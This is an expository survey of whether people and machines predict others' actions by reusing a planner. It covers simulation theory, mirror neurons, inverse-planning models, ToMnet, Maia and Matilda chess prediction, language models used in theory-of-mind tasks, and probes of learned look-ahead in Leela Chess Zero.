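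But the prediction error over mugs could also count as egocentric. A person without a mug doesn't care much about it, so if she expects the owner to sell for a low price, she may be projecting her own indifference. A simulationist can therefore treat her low estimate as a failure of quarantine, while a supporter of the theory account can treat it as a false belief about how ownership affects people. Giving the observer her own mug before she predicts would help distinguish the two explanations. Her estimate should rise if she projects her own feelings. If it stays low, she is more likely to be relying on a fixed belief about prices, although she might also be correcting for having the mug.

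Heal's restricted version of simulation avoids these cases, because wanting eight dollars for a one-dollar ticket is not a rational step. By the time Stich and Nichols replied to her in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, they doubted that it was useful to ask which side wins. In a later book, they concluded only that accurate predictions probably come from simulation and inaccurate ones from something else, since people are good at predicting what others will infer from evidence and bad at predicting biased decisions. Saxe disagrees with this division, because a theory made of useful shortcuts will also be right most of the time.

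### Leaked inputs and reused planners

Whichever side is right about the mug and marriage cases, mistakenly attributing one's own knowledge or desires to someone else is little evidence of how one gets from beliefs and desires to actions. Suppose someone has bricked up the gap in the maze from the earlier sections. The observer knows this, but the agent, who wants B, does not. An agent that thinks the gap is open will go around the wall with probability 0.018. If the observer forgets to set aside her own knowledge 30% of the time, the average probability she gives to the agent going around will be 0.7 × 0.018 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0.31. She will make exactly this error whether she uses her own planner, a separate model of how agents plan, or a table with one entry for open gaps and one for bricked-up gaps.

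An observer's own desires can leak into predictions about others without going through a planner. In inverse planning, an observer who likes A and assumes that others do too will give A a higher prior. If an agent then goes through the open gap, an observer with equal priors gives A a probability of 0.21, while one with a prior of 0.7 for A gives it 0.39. Both observers use the same likelihoods from the planner. False consensus would therefore appear in the model even if the observer used someone else's software to work out the routes.

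The experiments also were not designed to test planning. Signing a release, paying a fine and pricing a mug are single choices, so an observer can predict them without working out a sequence of actions. Evidence that people reuse their own planner to predict others would have to come from planning errors that also appear in their predictions, such as the overlooked long routes in the previous section.

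Expecting too much rationality is the error that comes closest to this. If people expected others to find shortcuts that they would miss themselves, they could not be running their own planner as they do when they walk. They might still be running it for longer, since someone predicting a commuter's route has time to study the map. Researchers could test this by giving people the same few seconds to predict a route as to choose one. If people still predicted better routes for others than they found for themselves, it would be hard to argue that the predictions came from the same planner.

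## What do mirror neurons and motor simulation add?

Mirror neurons are brain cells that respond both when an animal performs an act and when it sees another individual perform it. They seem to be more direct evidence of reuse than people's errors about mugs and lottery tickets, because some of the cells used for acting are active while the animal only watches. How much they add depends on what the cells represent and on whether the observer needs them to understand the act.

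### Cells that respond to doing and seeing

Giuseppe di Pellegrino and others reported the first mirror neurons in 1992. They were in macaques, in F5, a part of the premotor cortex that helps control the hand and mouth. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the two main types. A strictly congruent cell responds when the monkey performs an act, such as gripping something between thumb and index finger, and when it sees the same act. A broadly congruent cell might respond when the monkey uses that grip and when it sees someone grasp with the whole hand or the mouth. In a larger study in 1996, Vittorio Gallese and others found that 31.5% of the mirror neurons were strictly congruent and 60.9% were broadly congruent.

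The broadly congruent cells suggested that mirror neurons represent the goal of grasping something, whatever the movement. Two later findings strengthened this idea. Maria Alessandra Umiltà and others (2001) found that some of the cells respond even when part or all of the observed action is hidden, so the monkey doesn't need to see the fingers close. Leonardo Fogassi and others (2005) recorded from cells in the inferior parietal lobule, further back in the brain, while monkeys watched an experimenter grasp an apple to eat it or grasp an object to put it in a cup. Some cells responded much more strongly to one kind of grasp than the other, even before the hand began to move towards the mouth or the cup.

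Gallese and Goldman (1998) took mirror neurons as evidence for the simulation account. On their view, an observer's motor system produces the plan that would make her act as the agent does, and this plan gives her access to the agent's goal. Rizzolatti, Fogassi and Gallese (2001, quoted in Tarhan, Watson and Buxbaum 2015) made the stronger claim that an observer understands an action when it causes her motor system to "resonate". This claim became known as the direct-matching hypothesis.

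### Movement, target, plan and reason

When a man reaches for a cup, an observer might want to know his movement, its immediate target, his plan, or his reason. The movement is the path of his arm and the opening of his fingers, and the target is the cup. His plan may be to carry the cup to the sink, rinse it and fill it with coffee, and his reason may be that a guest has just arrived.

Motor activity could plausibly give an observer the movement and the target, since a system that controls reaching has to represent both. Fogassi's cells suggest that it might also give her the next step. But a familiar sequence such as grasping and then eating could be a cached policy, stored as a chain of movements, and an observer who reused that chain would be using her own motor system without running a planner. The reason for the man's action is the hardest to get from motor activity, because nothing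 in his arm movement refers to the guest.

Even the next step can be hard to infer. Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod objected in 2005 that one movement can serve many intentions, so copying the movement doesn't reveal which intention the agent has. The man might reach for the cup in the same way whether he means to drink from it or wash it.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises more recent work that offers a partial reply. People's movements carry some information about what they intend to do next, and this could help the motor system select the right chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man takes the cup by the rim 70% of the time when he is going to wash it and 40% of the time when he is going to drink. If both are equally likely beforehand, seeing him take it by the rim raises the probability of washing to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or about 0.64. But a visual system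 that had learned the two frequencies could use this evidence just as well.

### Running one's own controller

Whether motor machinery could infer the target of another person's reach is partly an engineering question. *Mental state inference using visual control parameters* (Oztop, Wolpert and Kawato, 2005) answers it with a computer model that uses the same components for reaching and for watching others reach.

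When the model reaches for something, one component measures the distance from hand to target and another computes a movement to reduce it. Vision is slow, so a third component, the forward model, predicts the distance after the movement. The cycle repeats until the distance is zero.

To interpret someone else's reach, the model guesses a target and measures how the other person's distance from it changes. It also runs its own controller on the guessed target, with the output to the muscles blocked, so that the forward model's predictions take the place of vision. It then compares the predicted distances with the observed ones. If there are only a few possible targets, it rejects those with the larger errors. If the target could be anywhere, it makes small random changes to its guess to find ones that reduce the error.

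Suppose a hand starts 30 cm from both a cup and a phone. The controller predicts that a hand reaching for either object would be 20 cm from it after one step and 10 cm after two. The observed hand is 21 and then 11 cm from the cup, and 27 and then 26 cm from the phone. The squared errors add up to 1 + 1 = 2 for the cup and 49 + 256 = 305 for the phone, so the model infers that the person wants the cup.

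This has the same structure as inverse planning and is a clear case of reuse. But the controller only reduces a distance step by step and doesn't compare sequences of actions, so it isn't a planner in the sense used here. Oztop and colleagues also simulated spiral reaches and deceptive ones, in which the actor and observer use different movement strategies. The simulations show only that a brain could infer targets this way.

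James Kilner, Karl Friston and Chris Frith proposed a related account in 2007, based on predictive coding, in which each level of a hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below and receives back the part it failed to predict. A guess about the man's intention leads to a prediction of his immediate goal, then of his movement, and finally of what the observer will see. If he reaches further to the left than predicted, the error passes upwards and changes the guesses until the error is small.

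This account deals with Jacob and Jeannerod's objection by giving the observer prior expectations. If drinking and washing would produce the same grasp, both predict it equally well, so prediction errors can't distinguish between them. An observer who has seen a sink full of dirty cups and gives washing a prior probability of 0.8 will still give it 0.8 after seeing the grasp. Here the observer infers the intention from the context, and the motor system only confirms that the movement is compatible with it.

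### Which comes first, the goal or the mirroring?

Gergely Csibra proposed the reverse of the order that direct matching assumes. As Pomiechowska and Csibra describe it, the observer first interprets the action, and that interpretation causes the motor activity. For example, after working out that the man wants the cup, she might activate her own way of getting a cup to predict how his hand will move.

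The two findings about goals fit Csibra's proposal at least as well as they fit direct matching. When the grasp is hidden, the cells have no complete movement to match, so something else has to indicate that a grasp is happening. In Fogassi's experiment, the monkeys may have guessed the next step from the object or the cup. Under Csibra's proposal, observers can still use their motor systems for prediction, but need another way to identify the goal.

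Direct matching also implies that a cell should represent a seen action in the same way as a performed one. The 1996 study was a weak test of this, because its data showed only whether each cell responded, not how strongly. Pomper, Shams and colleagues (2023) tested this more strictly in *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails in macaque ventral premotor*. Two macaques lifted, twisted or shifted identical-looking objects, and a coloured light showed them which action would work. They also watched a person do the same. The researchers recorded 177 mirror neurons and divided the action into 12 periods, which gave 2,124 combinations of cell and period.

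In 458 of these combinations, the cell's activity distinguished between the three actions when the monkey watched them. A cell could do this without using the same code for performing and watching. For example, it might fire most for lifting when the monkey acts but most for twisting when the monkey watches. Pomper and colleagues found a shared code in only 6% to 18% of the 458 cases, depending on how strictly they defined it. Under the two looser definitions, about a fifth of the cells had a shared code at some point, more than expected by chance, but almost all of these cells used a different code at other times.

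Pomper and colleagues also trained a program to identify actions from the combined activity of all 177 cells. When trained on activity recorded while monkeys watched actions, the program identified the watched action perfectly at the moment the object reached its final position. When trained on activity recorded while monkeys acted, it identified at most 50% to 60% of the watched actions, where guessing would give 33%. The cells' activity therefore differs clearly between watched actions, but the patterns mostly don't match those that occur when the monkey acts. Pomper and colleagues suggest that the cells follow the pursuit of a goal from the observer's point of view.

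Researchers also dispute how mirror neurons originate. Cecilia Heyes and others argue that mirror responses come from associative learning. A monkey or a child often sees its own hand close while it is grasping, so the sight and the motor command become linked. A cell could acquire mirror properties this way even if the observer never used it to understand anyone.

### Recognising actions one cannot perform

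In a 2009 critique, Gregory Hickok objected that nobody had shown that monkeys need mirror neurons to understand actions, and that in people, the ability to perform actions and the ability to understand them do not always occur together. He also judged the mirror neuron theory of speech perception "incorrect in any strong form", according to Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024). A reply to his later book, *Reflections on Gregory Hickok's The myth of mirror neurons*, accepts that mirror neurons are not the basis of action understanding but argues that he goes too far in denying the motor system any significant role.

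Evidence from brain damage is hard to interpret. Many patients with damage to the motor system have trouble recognising actions, but their damage usually extends to other parts of the brain. Other patients recognise actions normally though they cannot perform them well. One, known as J.R., lost the ability to perform actions over three years but still recognised them as quickly and accurately as other people did.

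People born without arms provide a cleaner test, because they have never made the arm movements they see. In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Vannuscorps and Caramazza used evidence from five such people to argue against motor simulation theories. Their follow-up, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), added three more people and partly revised the conclusion.

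In the first experiment, participants watched an actress mime 20 arm actions, such as playing a guitar. Each clip first lasted a third of a second and grew longer in steps until the participant could name the action. The people born without upper limbs needed a median of 4.3 steps, compared with 4.7 for 27 people with typical limbs. In the second experiment, participants saw only 12 moving dots, most of them marking the actor's joints.

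| Actions shown as dots | Born without upper limbs (7 people) | Typical limbs (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 arm actions | 10 recognised | 14 recognised |
| 20 other actions | 18 recognised | 17 recognised |

The figures are medians and exclude an eighth person, who was also born without legs and did worse on both kinds of action. Both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions when an actor mimed them in ordinary videos. Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that people normally recognise actions by sight and that covert imitation helps when the view is poor, perhaps by keeping the movement in memory longer. They acknowledge that people born without arms may have developed unusually good visual recognition, but consider this less likely because patients like J.R., who lost their motor abilities as adults, also recognise actions well.

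*Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* casts doubt on one of the usual signs of motor simulation. When people judge whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand, they take longer if the position would be awkward for their own hand. Psychologists have often taken this delay as evidence that people imagine moving their own hand, but the study found the same delay in a man born without upper limbs.

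Heyes and Catmur (2022), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, review a decade of brain-imaging, patient and brain-stimulation studies. They conclude that areas with mirror neurons help distinguish features such as types of grip, but do not help observers infer intentions. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* (2026) argues that other brain regions must contribute when observers recognise actions they can't perform themselves.

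These results are strong evidence against the claim that observers have to copy a movement to understand it, but weaker evidence against the claim that they use their own planner to predict others. A woman born without arms can still plan a trip to the station or work out how to open a jar with her feet, and she might use the same planner to predict what someone else will do. Naming a mimed action doesn't test whether she does, because it doesn't require her to work out a sequence of steps.

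### Simulating a whole body

Observers could also use a general model of how bodies move. *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains by inverse planning* (Qian, Kryven and colleagues, 2021) tested this with recordings of actors reaching for one of up to 18 objects on a table. The recordings stopped partway, and participants guessed the target.

The body model plans low-energy reaches to every object with a simulated skeleton, taking account of its joints, its balance and any obstacles. It then compares the wrist's planned path with its observed path:

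P(movement | target) ∝ exp(−β × distance between the paths)

The three rival models don't plan. One favours the object nearest the wrist, another extends the wrist's path in a straight line, and the third extends it along a parabola.

The body model predicted people's guesses slightly better early in a reach, mainly when the actor had to reach over or around a transparent barrier. In one case, it identified the target as soon as the arm began to rise, while the parabola model identified it only after the wrist had passed over the barrier. As the hand approached the object, the simpler models predicted the guesses as well or better.

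The advantage was clearest in the third experiment, where 30 participants chose among three to seven objects, but it appeared there only at early stopping points with the barrier. Qian and colleagues call the differences in the second experiment "quite small" and suggest that people use the simpler methods when these are accurate enough. They also say that noise in the recordings and the simple skeleton they used may have made the body model less accurate.

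Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, study longer sequences of actions. Their model, GenEA, first chooses actions such as picking up a block or jumping to a platform. It then computes the body's movements and simulates how gravity affects the objects. For example, picking up one block may let the blocks above it fall into place, which saves several steps. GenEA uses a softmax to give more weight to whole plans with lower total kinetic energy.

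Each of the three experiments had 60 participants. GenEA's answers correlated with people's at 0.88 for inferring goals and actions from block structures, 0.93 for judging whether someone had used one hand or two, and 0.91 for judging how hard it would be to cross a row of platforms. People and GenEA both rated light wooden platforms as harder to cross than heavy stone ones, while a version of GenEA without gravity did not. GenEA also outperformed ChatGPT 5 and simple rules such as counting the blocks left to move.

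People answered faster when GenEA gave one option a much higher probability than the other, with correlations of −0.54 and −0.59 in the two block experiments. This is evidence about how people reach their answers, but it doesn't show that they search for plans, because any method that strongly favors one option in the same cases could produce the same pattern.

Shah and colleagues say GenEA could represent a particular person's body, including the observer's own, so it is compatible with the observer either reusing their own planner or using a separate one. They present it as an account at Marr's computational level. The program searches every sequence of actions its rules allow, but they suggest the mind may approximate the result with a collection of smaller models.

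## Can a system that learns from behaviour predict agents without a planner?

Nobody can see whether a person watching someone else is running a planner. Computer programs are easier to study because their programmers decide whether they call one. If a program that never calls a planner predicts agents well, then prediction doesn't require one, at least in the cases tested.

A system can predict familiar behaviour from stored answers, so a fair test has to include something new, such as an unfamiliar agent, goal or layout. A system may handle one of these and fail on another. A neural network might also learn to do something like planning internally, so "without a planner" here means only that nobody built one in.

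### Recognising goals from landmarks

Ramírez and Geffner's method runs a planner twice for every possible goal. Later programs instead use landmarks, which are facts or actions that no plan for a goal can avoid. These programs don't learn from behaviour, but they show how much an observer can infer from a description of the task without searching for plans.

Suppose a woman is making tea, coffee or cocoa. Tea requires hot water and a tea bag, coffee hot water and ground beans, and cocoa hot milk and cocoa powder. Once she boils the kettle, she has reached one of the two landmarks for tea, one of the two for coffee and none for cocoa. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) describes a refinement that also weights each landmark by how informative it is. In a simple version, hot water gets half the weight of ground beans because two goals require it. Coffee then scores 0.5 /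 1.5, or 0.33, if she has only boiled the kettle, and 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, if she has only ground the beans.

*Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2016) reported that its program was more accurate than the best existing method on every available dataset and about ten times as fast. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) extended the work and made a more modest claim about accuracy, finding it comparable to that of other leading methods, and often higher, with much faster recognition. *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) found that the quality of landmarks generally matters more than their number, so finding more of them doesn't always help.

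A landmark program can handle a new layout or goal because it recomputes the landmarks from the new description. But it ignores how efficient the agent's route is for each goal. While the gap in the maze is open, an agent at the fork can reach either A or B by either route, so neither route is a landmark for either goal. If the agent goes around, an inverse planner gives A a probability of 0.976, while a program that only counts landmarks does not favour A. Landmarks should therefore work best for goals with many distinctive steps, such as recipes, and worst for movement through open space.

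### Learning to predict planners

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, removed both the planner and the description of the task. Their neural network, ToMnet, learns to predict agents from the behaviour of many of them. One part condenses an agent's past journeys into a short list of numbers. A second part condenses what the agent has done so far in the current maze, and a third combines these summaries with the maze to predict what the agent will do next. All three parts are trained together. The network's weights capture what the agents have in common and act as a prior, while the summary of past journeys adapts the predictions to one agent.

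Each of the simplest agents chose among five actions at random, with its own fixed probabilities. In one population, almost every agent strongly favoured a single action. An exact Bayesian observer who had seen an agent from this population move up once would give a probability of 0.96 to its moving up again. In a population with more varied habits, the probability would be only 0.25. Networks trained on each population came close to the exact answers, but they predicted less well for agents from a different population.

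A harder test used agents that planned. Each maze was 11 squares by 11, with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects, and the agents used value iteration to find the best route to their preferred object. ToMnet received an agent's path in one maze as input and predicted its behaviour in another. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that the predictions qualitatively matched the agents' behaviour. If an agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, the network predicted that the agent would seek the same object from anywhere in the new maze. When an agent had taken the nearest object, the network predicted that the agent would again take one nearby.

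ToMnet therefore approximates a planner even in mazes it has never seen. The planning took place earlier, when the agents produced the training data.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also used agents that were themselves neural networks trained by reward. They trained ToMnet on 120 of these and tested it on another 120. Some agents were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet inferred an agent's type from its past journeys and predicted, for instance, that a blind agent would continue until it hit a wall. It also separated the agents without memory into left-hand and right-hand wall-followers, a difference the researchers hadn't known about. An inverse planner that expected efficient routes would have modelled either group poorly.

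The network also learned to predict actions based on false beliefs. In some mazes, the objects swapped places when the agent reached an intermediate target. If the swap happened out of the agent's sight, the agent headed for where its preferred object had been. ToMnet received the whole maze as input, but it predicted that distant swaps would affect the agent much less than nearby ones. This pattern appeared even when the training data contained no swaps. However, the network did not learn exactly how far the agents could see, and it somewhat overestimated the effect of swaps beyond that distance.

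These results are good evidence that a program can learn to predict planning agents in new layouts without calling a planner. They cover a narrow range, though, because the same process generated the training and test mazes. The main experiments don't compare ToMnet with an inverse planner. ToMnet also needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant, a point that *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites from Julian Jara-Ettinger. To see that many in six months, an infant would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. Infants must therefore start with more than ToMnet does or learn more efficiently, though what they start with need not be a planner.

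### A network against an inverse planner

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly. Its simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The researchers trained a network on 2,040 journeys by 15 pedestrians. The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from their earlier journeys and part of the current one, then uses these estimates to predict the destination.

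The rival inverse planner starts with how often the pedestrian has visited each place. It then updates these probabilities with a softmax rule that favours steps towards the destination:

P(next step | goal) ∝ exp(−β × remaining distance to the goal)

This rule suits the simulation well because the pedestrians take nearly the shortest path. The table gives the percentage of destinations each method identified correctly, with 480 journeys in each test.

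| Pedestrians | Beliefs about closed places | Share of path seen | Network | Inverse planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Same as in training | Half | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| New | Same as in training | Half | 36.1% | 40.4% |
| Same as in training | New combinations | Half | 34.4% | 34.0% |
| New | New combinations | Half | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Same as in training | Same as in training | All | 55.6% | 93.1% |
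| New | New combinations | All | 55.9% | 94.2% |

Halfway along the path, the network did about as well as the inverse planner for familiar pedestrians. The network's 1.5-point lead was about seven journeys, which could easily be chance. The inverse planner was more accurate for new pedestrians with familiar beliefs than for familiar pedestrians, but the network's accuracy hardly changed. The new pedestrians may have been more predictable, because guessing from past visits alone was right 15.4% of the time for them and 12.3% for the familiar ones. If so, only the inverse planner benefited from that predictability.

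The large gap at the end of the path results partly from the network's design. The network averages its representation over every step, so the last step, which is the destination itself, has little influence. A network with a different design might avoid this problem.

Doering and colleagues also trained a version of the network without the part that estimates beliefs, and its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the full version's. The explicit estimates are still useful because researchers can edit them and see how the prediction changes. When they marked a destination as closed in the network's estimate of a pedestrian's beliefs, the predicted probability of the pedestrian going there fell. Inverse planning is attractive partly because it can predict what an agent would do if its beliefs were different, and this network could do so to some extent without a planner.

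The main tests changed the pedestrians and their beliefs but kept the same map. On a new map, the inverse planner would need only the distances, whereas this network receives no map and has to learn the layout from journeys. A planner should help most on a new map, so we can't infer from the near tie halfway along the path how the two would compare there.

### Assumptions in place of data

An assumed planner can also supply predictions for situations that are missing from the data. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) tested this with a simulated robot car in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction). Trucks blocked the robot's lane and the lane to its right, so it needed to move left, ideally in front of a car with a simulated human driver. To see that this would work, the robot had to predict that the driver would slow down to make room.

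One predictor assumed that the driver planned five steps ahead to make progress, stay in lane and avoid collisions, and it learned from data how much the driver cared about each. The other, a neural network, learned to predict the driver's movements directly. Both were first trained on data from the driver alone on the road. The network learned from this that the driver kept going, so the robot using it waited for the car to pass. The robot using the planner model merged in front from the start, because the model predicted that a driver who wants to avoid collisions would slow down.

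More data did not correct the network's predictions when the data came from a robot driving at constant speed near the human driver. Letting the robot collect its own data did not help either. Because the network predicted that merging in front would fail, the robot never tried it and gathered no data on how the driver would react. The network reached a similar level of performance only after Swamy and colleagues supplied examples of ideal merges, and it still needed about ten times as much data.

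In this test, the assumed planner matched the simulated driver exactly. Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways, for example by adding blind spots, making it plan only one step ahead or having it panic when a car came close. The assumed planner still gave better results than the network when there was little data. With more data, the network matched it in most cases but did not outperform it.

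However, the scores measure how well the robot drove, not how accurately it predicted the driver. With an aggressive driver, the model that assumed a planner wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down a lot, so the robot merged in front. This turned out well because the robot didn't plan far enough ahead to find that move with accurate predictions. Swamy and colleagues expect a network with enough data of the right kind to do better in general. Their results support assuming a planner when data are scarce or omit the situation that matters, but provide little evidence about which method predicts better when data are plentiful.

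### Predicting human chess moves

Chess offers plentiful data from human games, and its planners play far better than any person. Reid McIlroy-Young and others used both in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Their program, Maia, is based on the neural network in AlphaZero, which uses search to choose strong moves. Maia instead learns to predict the move a human made, without search, and has a separate network for each range of skill. Adding a small search tended to make its predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues later adjusted the amount of search to fit the players and gained about two percentage points over imitation alone, so the effect of search depends on how a program uses it.

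No predictor could be right every time, because the same player may choose different moves in the same position. *Maia-2* (2024) puts the highest possible accuracy "far below 100%". It replaced the separate networks for different skill levels with a single network for all of them, and was 1.9 percentage points more accurate than the next best model. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces Maia-3, which learned from fast games played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025.

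*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tested whether a planner could improve on Maia-3. Matilda takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely and has a chess engine, usually Stockfish, search ahead and score each one. A small network, trained on human games, then uses these scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. The network can learn when people tend to find the engine's move, so it doesn't have to assume that they play perfectly.

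The table shows how often each program's top prediction matched the player's move. Matilda's figures include a small adjustment for each player's style.

| Lichess rating | Maia-3 | Matilda | Engine scores available in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 62.4% | 62.5% | Slower games only |
| 2600–2700 | 62.8% | 63.0% | Slower games only |
| 2700–2800 | 62.9% | 63.1% | Slower games only |
| 2800–2900 | 60.8% | 62.3% | All games |
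| 2900–3000 | 59.8% | 64.1% | All games |
| Over 3000 | 61.1% | 68.4% | All games |

Matilda mostly had no engine scores for players below 2800, so its small gains there don't show that search is useless for predicting them. Above 2800, search did help. Carlson trained two versions on the same games, one with engine scores and one without. The scores reduced the average surprisal of players' moves by 2.3% in the 2800–2900 range and by 9.6% above 3000. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so extra training on elite players' games doesn't explain the gain. The engine helped most when the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

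Cheating could exaggerate this benefit, since an engine is good at predicting someone who secretly uses one. At least 76% of the data from players rated over 3000 came from accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed these accounts, but some cheats may have escaped detection.

In the board game Go, search helped predict professionals' moves even before programs could beat the best players. It reduced surprise by 1.8% for professional games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% for those from 2025. For strong amateurs, it made almost no difference, although the amateur models had several times as much training data as the professional ones. Carlson concludes that imitation captures the moves players recognise as promising, while search adds the calculation experts use to check them. Amateurs also calculate, but perhaps not deeply or accurately enough for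 a strong engine's search to help predict their moves.

In these games, imitation alone gives fairly good predictions, and a planner adds most when the players are exceptionally good planners. Maia-3 still encounters many positions it has never seen. But the rules and the board are the same in every game, so chess does not test whether imitation would still work if the rules changed. An engine could plan under new rules at once, while Maia would need to learn from new games.

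### Language models inside inverse planning

Language models learn from a much wider record of human behaviour, most of it in writing. This helps with a practical weakness of inverse planning, the need for someone to specify the goals, beliefs and actions in advance. Researchers have combined the two methods, and the combinations differ in how much of the planner they keep.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) keeps the planner. In its stories, a game-show contestant tries to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy, some of them behind locked doors. A language model, GPT-3.5, translates the story into a formal description, and the program generates mazes that fit it. An inverse planner then infers the contestant's goal. Across 18 stories, NIPE matched the ratings of 46 people better than language models alone did, though the largest of those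 models, GPT-4, matched people moderately well on the simpler stories. Later language models might do better on their own, but NIPE has the advantage of not needing a language model that plans well. If the rules change so that a red key opens every door except red ones, the language model only has to translate the new rule, and the planner works out the consequences.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, gave the language model a much larger role. It proposes which mental states matter, suggests possible values for them and estimates the probabilities that connect them. For a man looking for milk, it might estimate how likely he is to open the fridge if he believes the milk is there. Bayes' rule then combines the estimates. The program adds another mental state, such as a belief, only if this increases

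utility = −(uncertainty about the answer) − α × (number of mental states)

where uncertainty is measured by entropy and α sets the penalty for complexity. Suppose that two answers are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 0.69. If including the man's belief changes their probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, entropy falls to 0.33, so the program includes the belief as long as α is below about 0.37. The rule rewards confidence, which is not the same as accuracy, and a poor estimate from the language model could make the program confidently wrong. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report the best results to date on several benchmarks.

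AutoToM is described as automated inverse planning, but it doesn't need a planner to search for the agent's best action. The language model directly supplies the probability of each action, so it acts as the policy in the calculation. If AutoToM outperforms asking the language model for the answer outright, that is evidence for dividing the problem into goals, beliefs and actions, but it isn't evidence for planning.

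Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, use a similar method and also train it on behaviour. Their test, MMToM-QA, has 600 questions about videos of a simulated person searching for things in a flat. For example, it may ask what the person is looking for or where they think it is. The researchers trained a small language model on the actions in 1,000 other synthetic videos and used it to correct a much larger one:

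P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_trained small(action) / P_untrained small(action)

If training doubles the small model's probability that someone looking for milk will open the fridge, the large model's probability also doubles before rescaling. This transfers what the small model learned without having to train the large one.

The best version answered 81.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.0% for people. Without training on the videos, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 69.4% and the 8-billion-parameter version 65.2%. Training on examples of agents' actions therefore seems to have helped more than making the model about fifty times larger. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how newer models would do.

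The same researchers gave the language models planning tasks in a household simulator. The smaller models became much less accurate as the number of steps increased, while the largest stayed accurate. If a model's estimates of other people's actions fail in the same way, they will be least reliable when those people have long plans, which is when an explicit planner would be most useful.

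## Do networks trained to predict a planner's choices plan internally?

ToMnet and Maia predict agents without a programmed planner, but they could have learned one during training. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes numbers called activations. Researchers can read and change these numbers to find out how the network reaches its answers. They have done this most thoroughly with networks that play games, including a chess network trained to predict the results of a search.

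### What would count as evidence?

Suppose a network receives a picture of a maze and a goal, and predicts that the agent's first step will be to the left. A planner would make this prediction because the left-hand route is open all the way to the goal, while a network without a planner might make it because agents in similar mazes usually went left.

If the network plans, its activations should contain information about the agent's later steps as well as the first. To check, researchers train a probe, a small program that predicts one piece of information from the activations, such as which way the agent will turn at the third junction. The activations also contain information about the maze, so a successful probe might have computed the route itself. Researchers therefore train a second probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If the second probe does much worse, the trained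 network probably computed most of the route.

A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers test whether it uses the information by changing its activations. For example, they could change the activations for a square far along the left-hand route to match those for a blocked square. If the network predicted a left turn because of where that route leads, it should now predict a right turn.

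A network that had memorised whole routes might pass both tests, because its record of each route could link the first step to the later ones. Researchers therefore also need to test the network on unfamiliar mazes where those routes fail.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish having a plan from searching for one. In their terms, a network has a plan if a simple probe can read its future actions from its activations, and editing those activations changes the actions correspondingly. It searches if it generates several possible plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best. For example, a commuter who knows his route by heart has a plan but doesn't search for one.

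### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. The search explores possible continuations, visits the promising ones more often, and plays the move with the most visits. Part of the network, called the policy network, gives a probability for every legal move. It is trained to match the share of visits each move received, so if the search spent 700 of its 1,000 visits on a knight move, the target for that move is 0.7. The policy network therefore learns to predict a planner, and it makes each prediction in a single pass through 15 layers.

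Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network with search turned off. They used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved but a much smaller one did not, to exclude positions solvable with simple patterns. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move.

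For each puzzle, they made a second version by adding, removing or moving one piece so that the winning first move no longer worked. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations on one square with those from the second version. Doing this in the tenth layer for the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. They made the same replacement on the other squares, leaving out the changed square and the one where the first move lands. The most influential of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

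The network passes information between squares through components called attention heads. One head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Removing this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. When the third move was a rook move, for example, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. In 60% of the longer puzzles, blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5, as one would expect if the network uses these heads to work out what the piece could do next.

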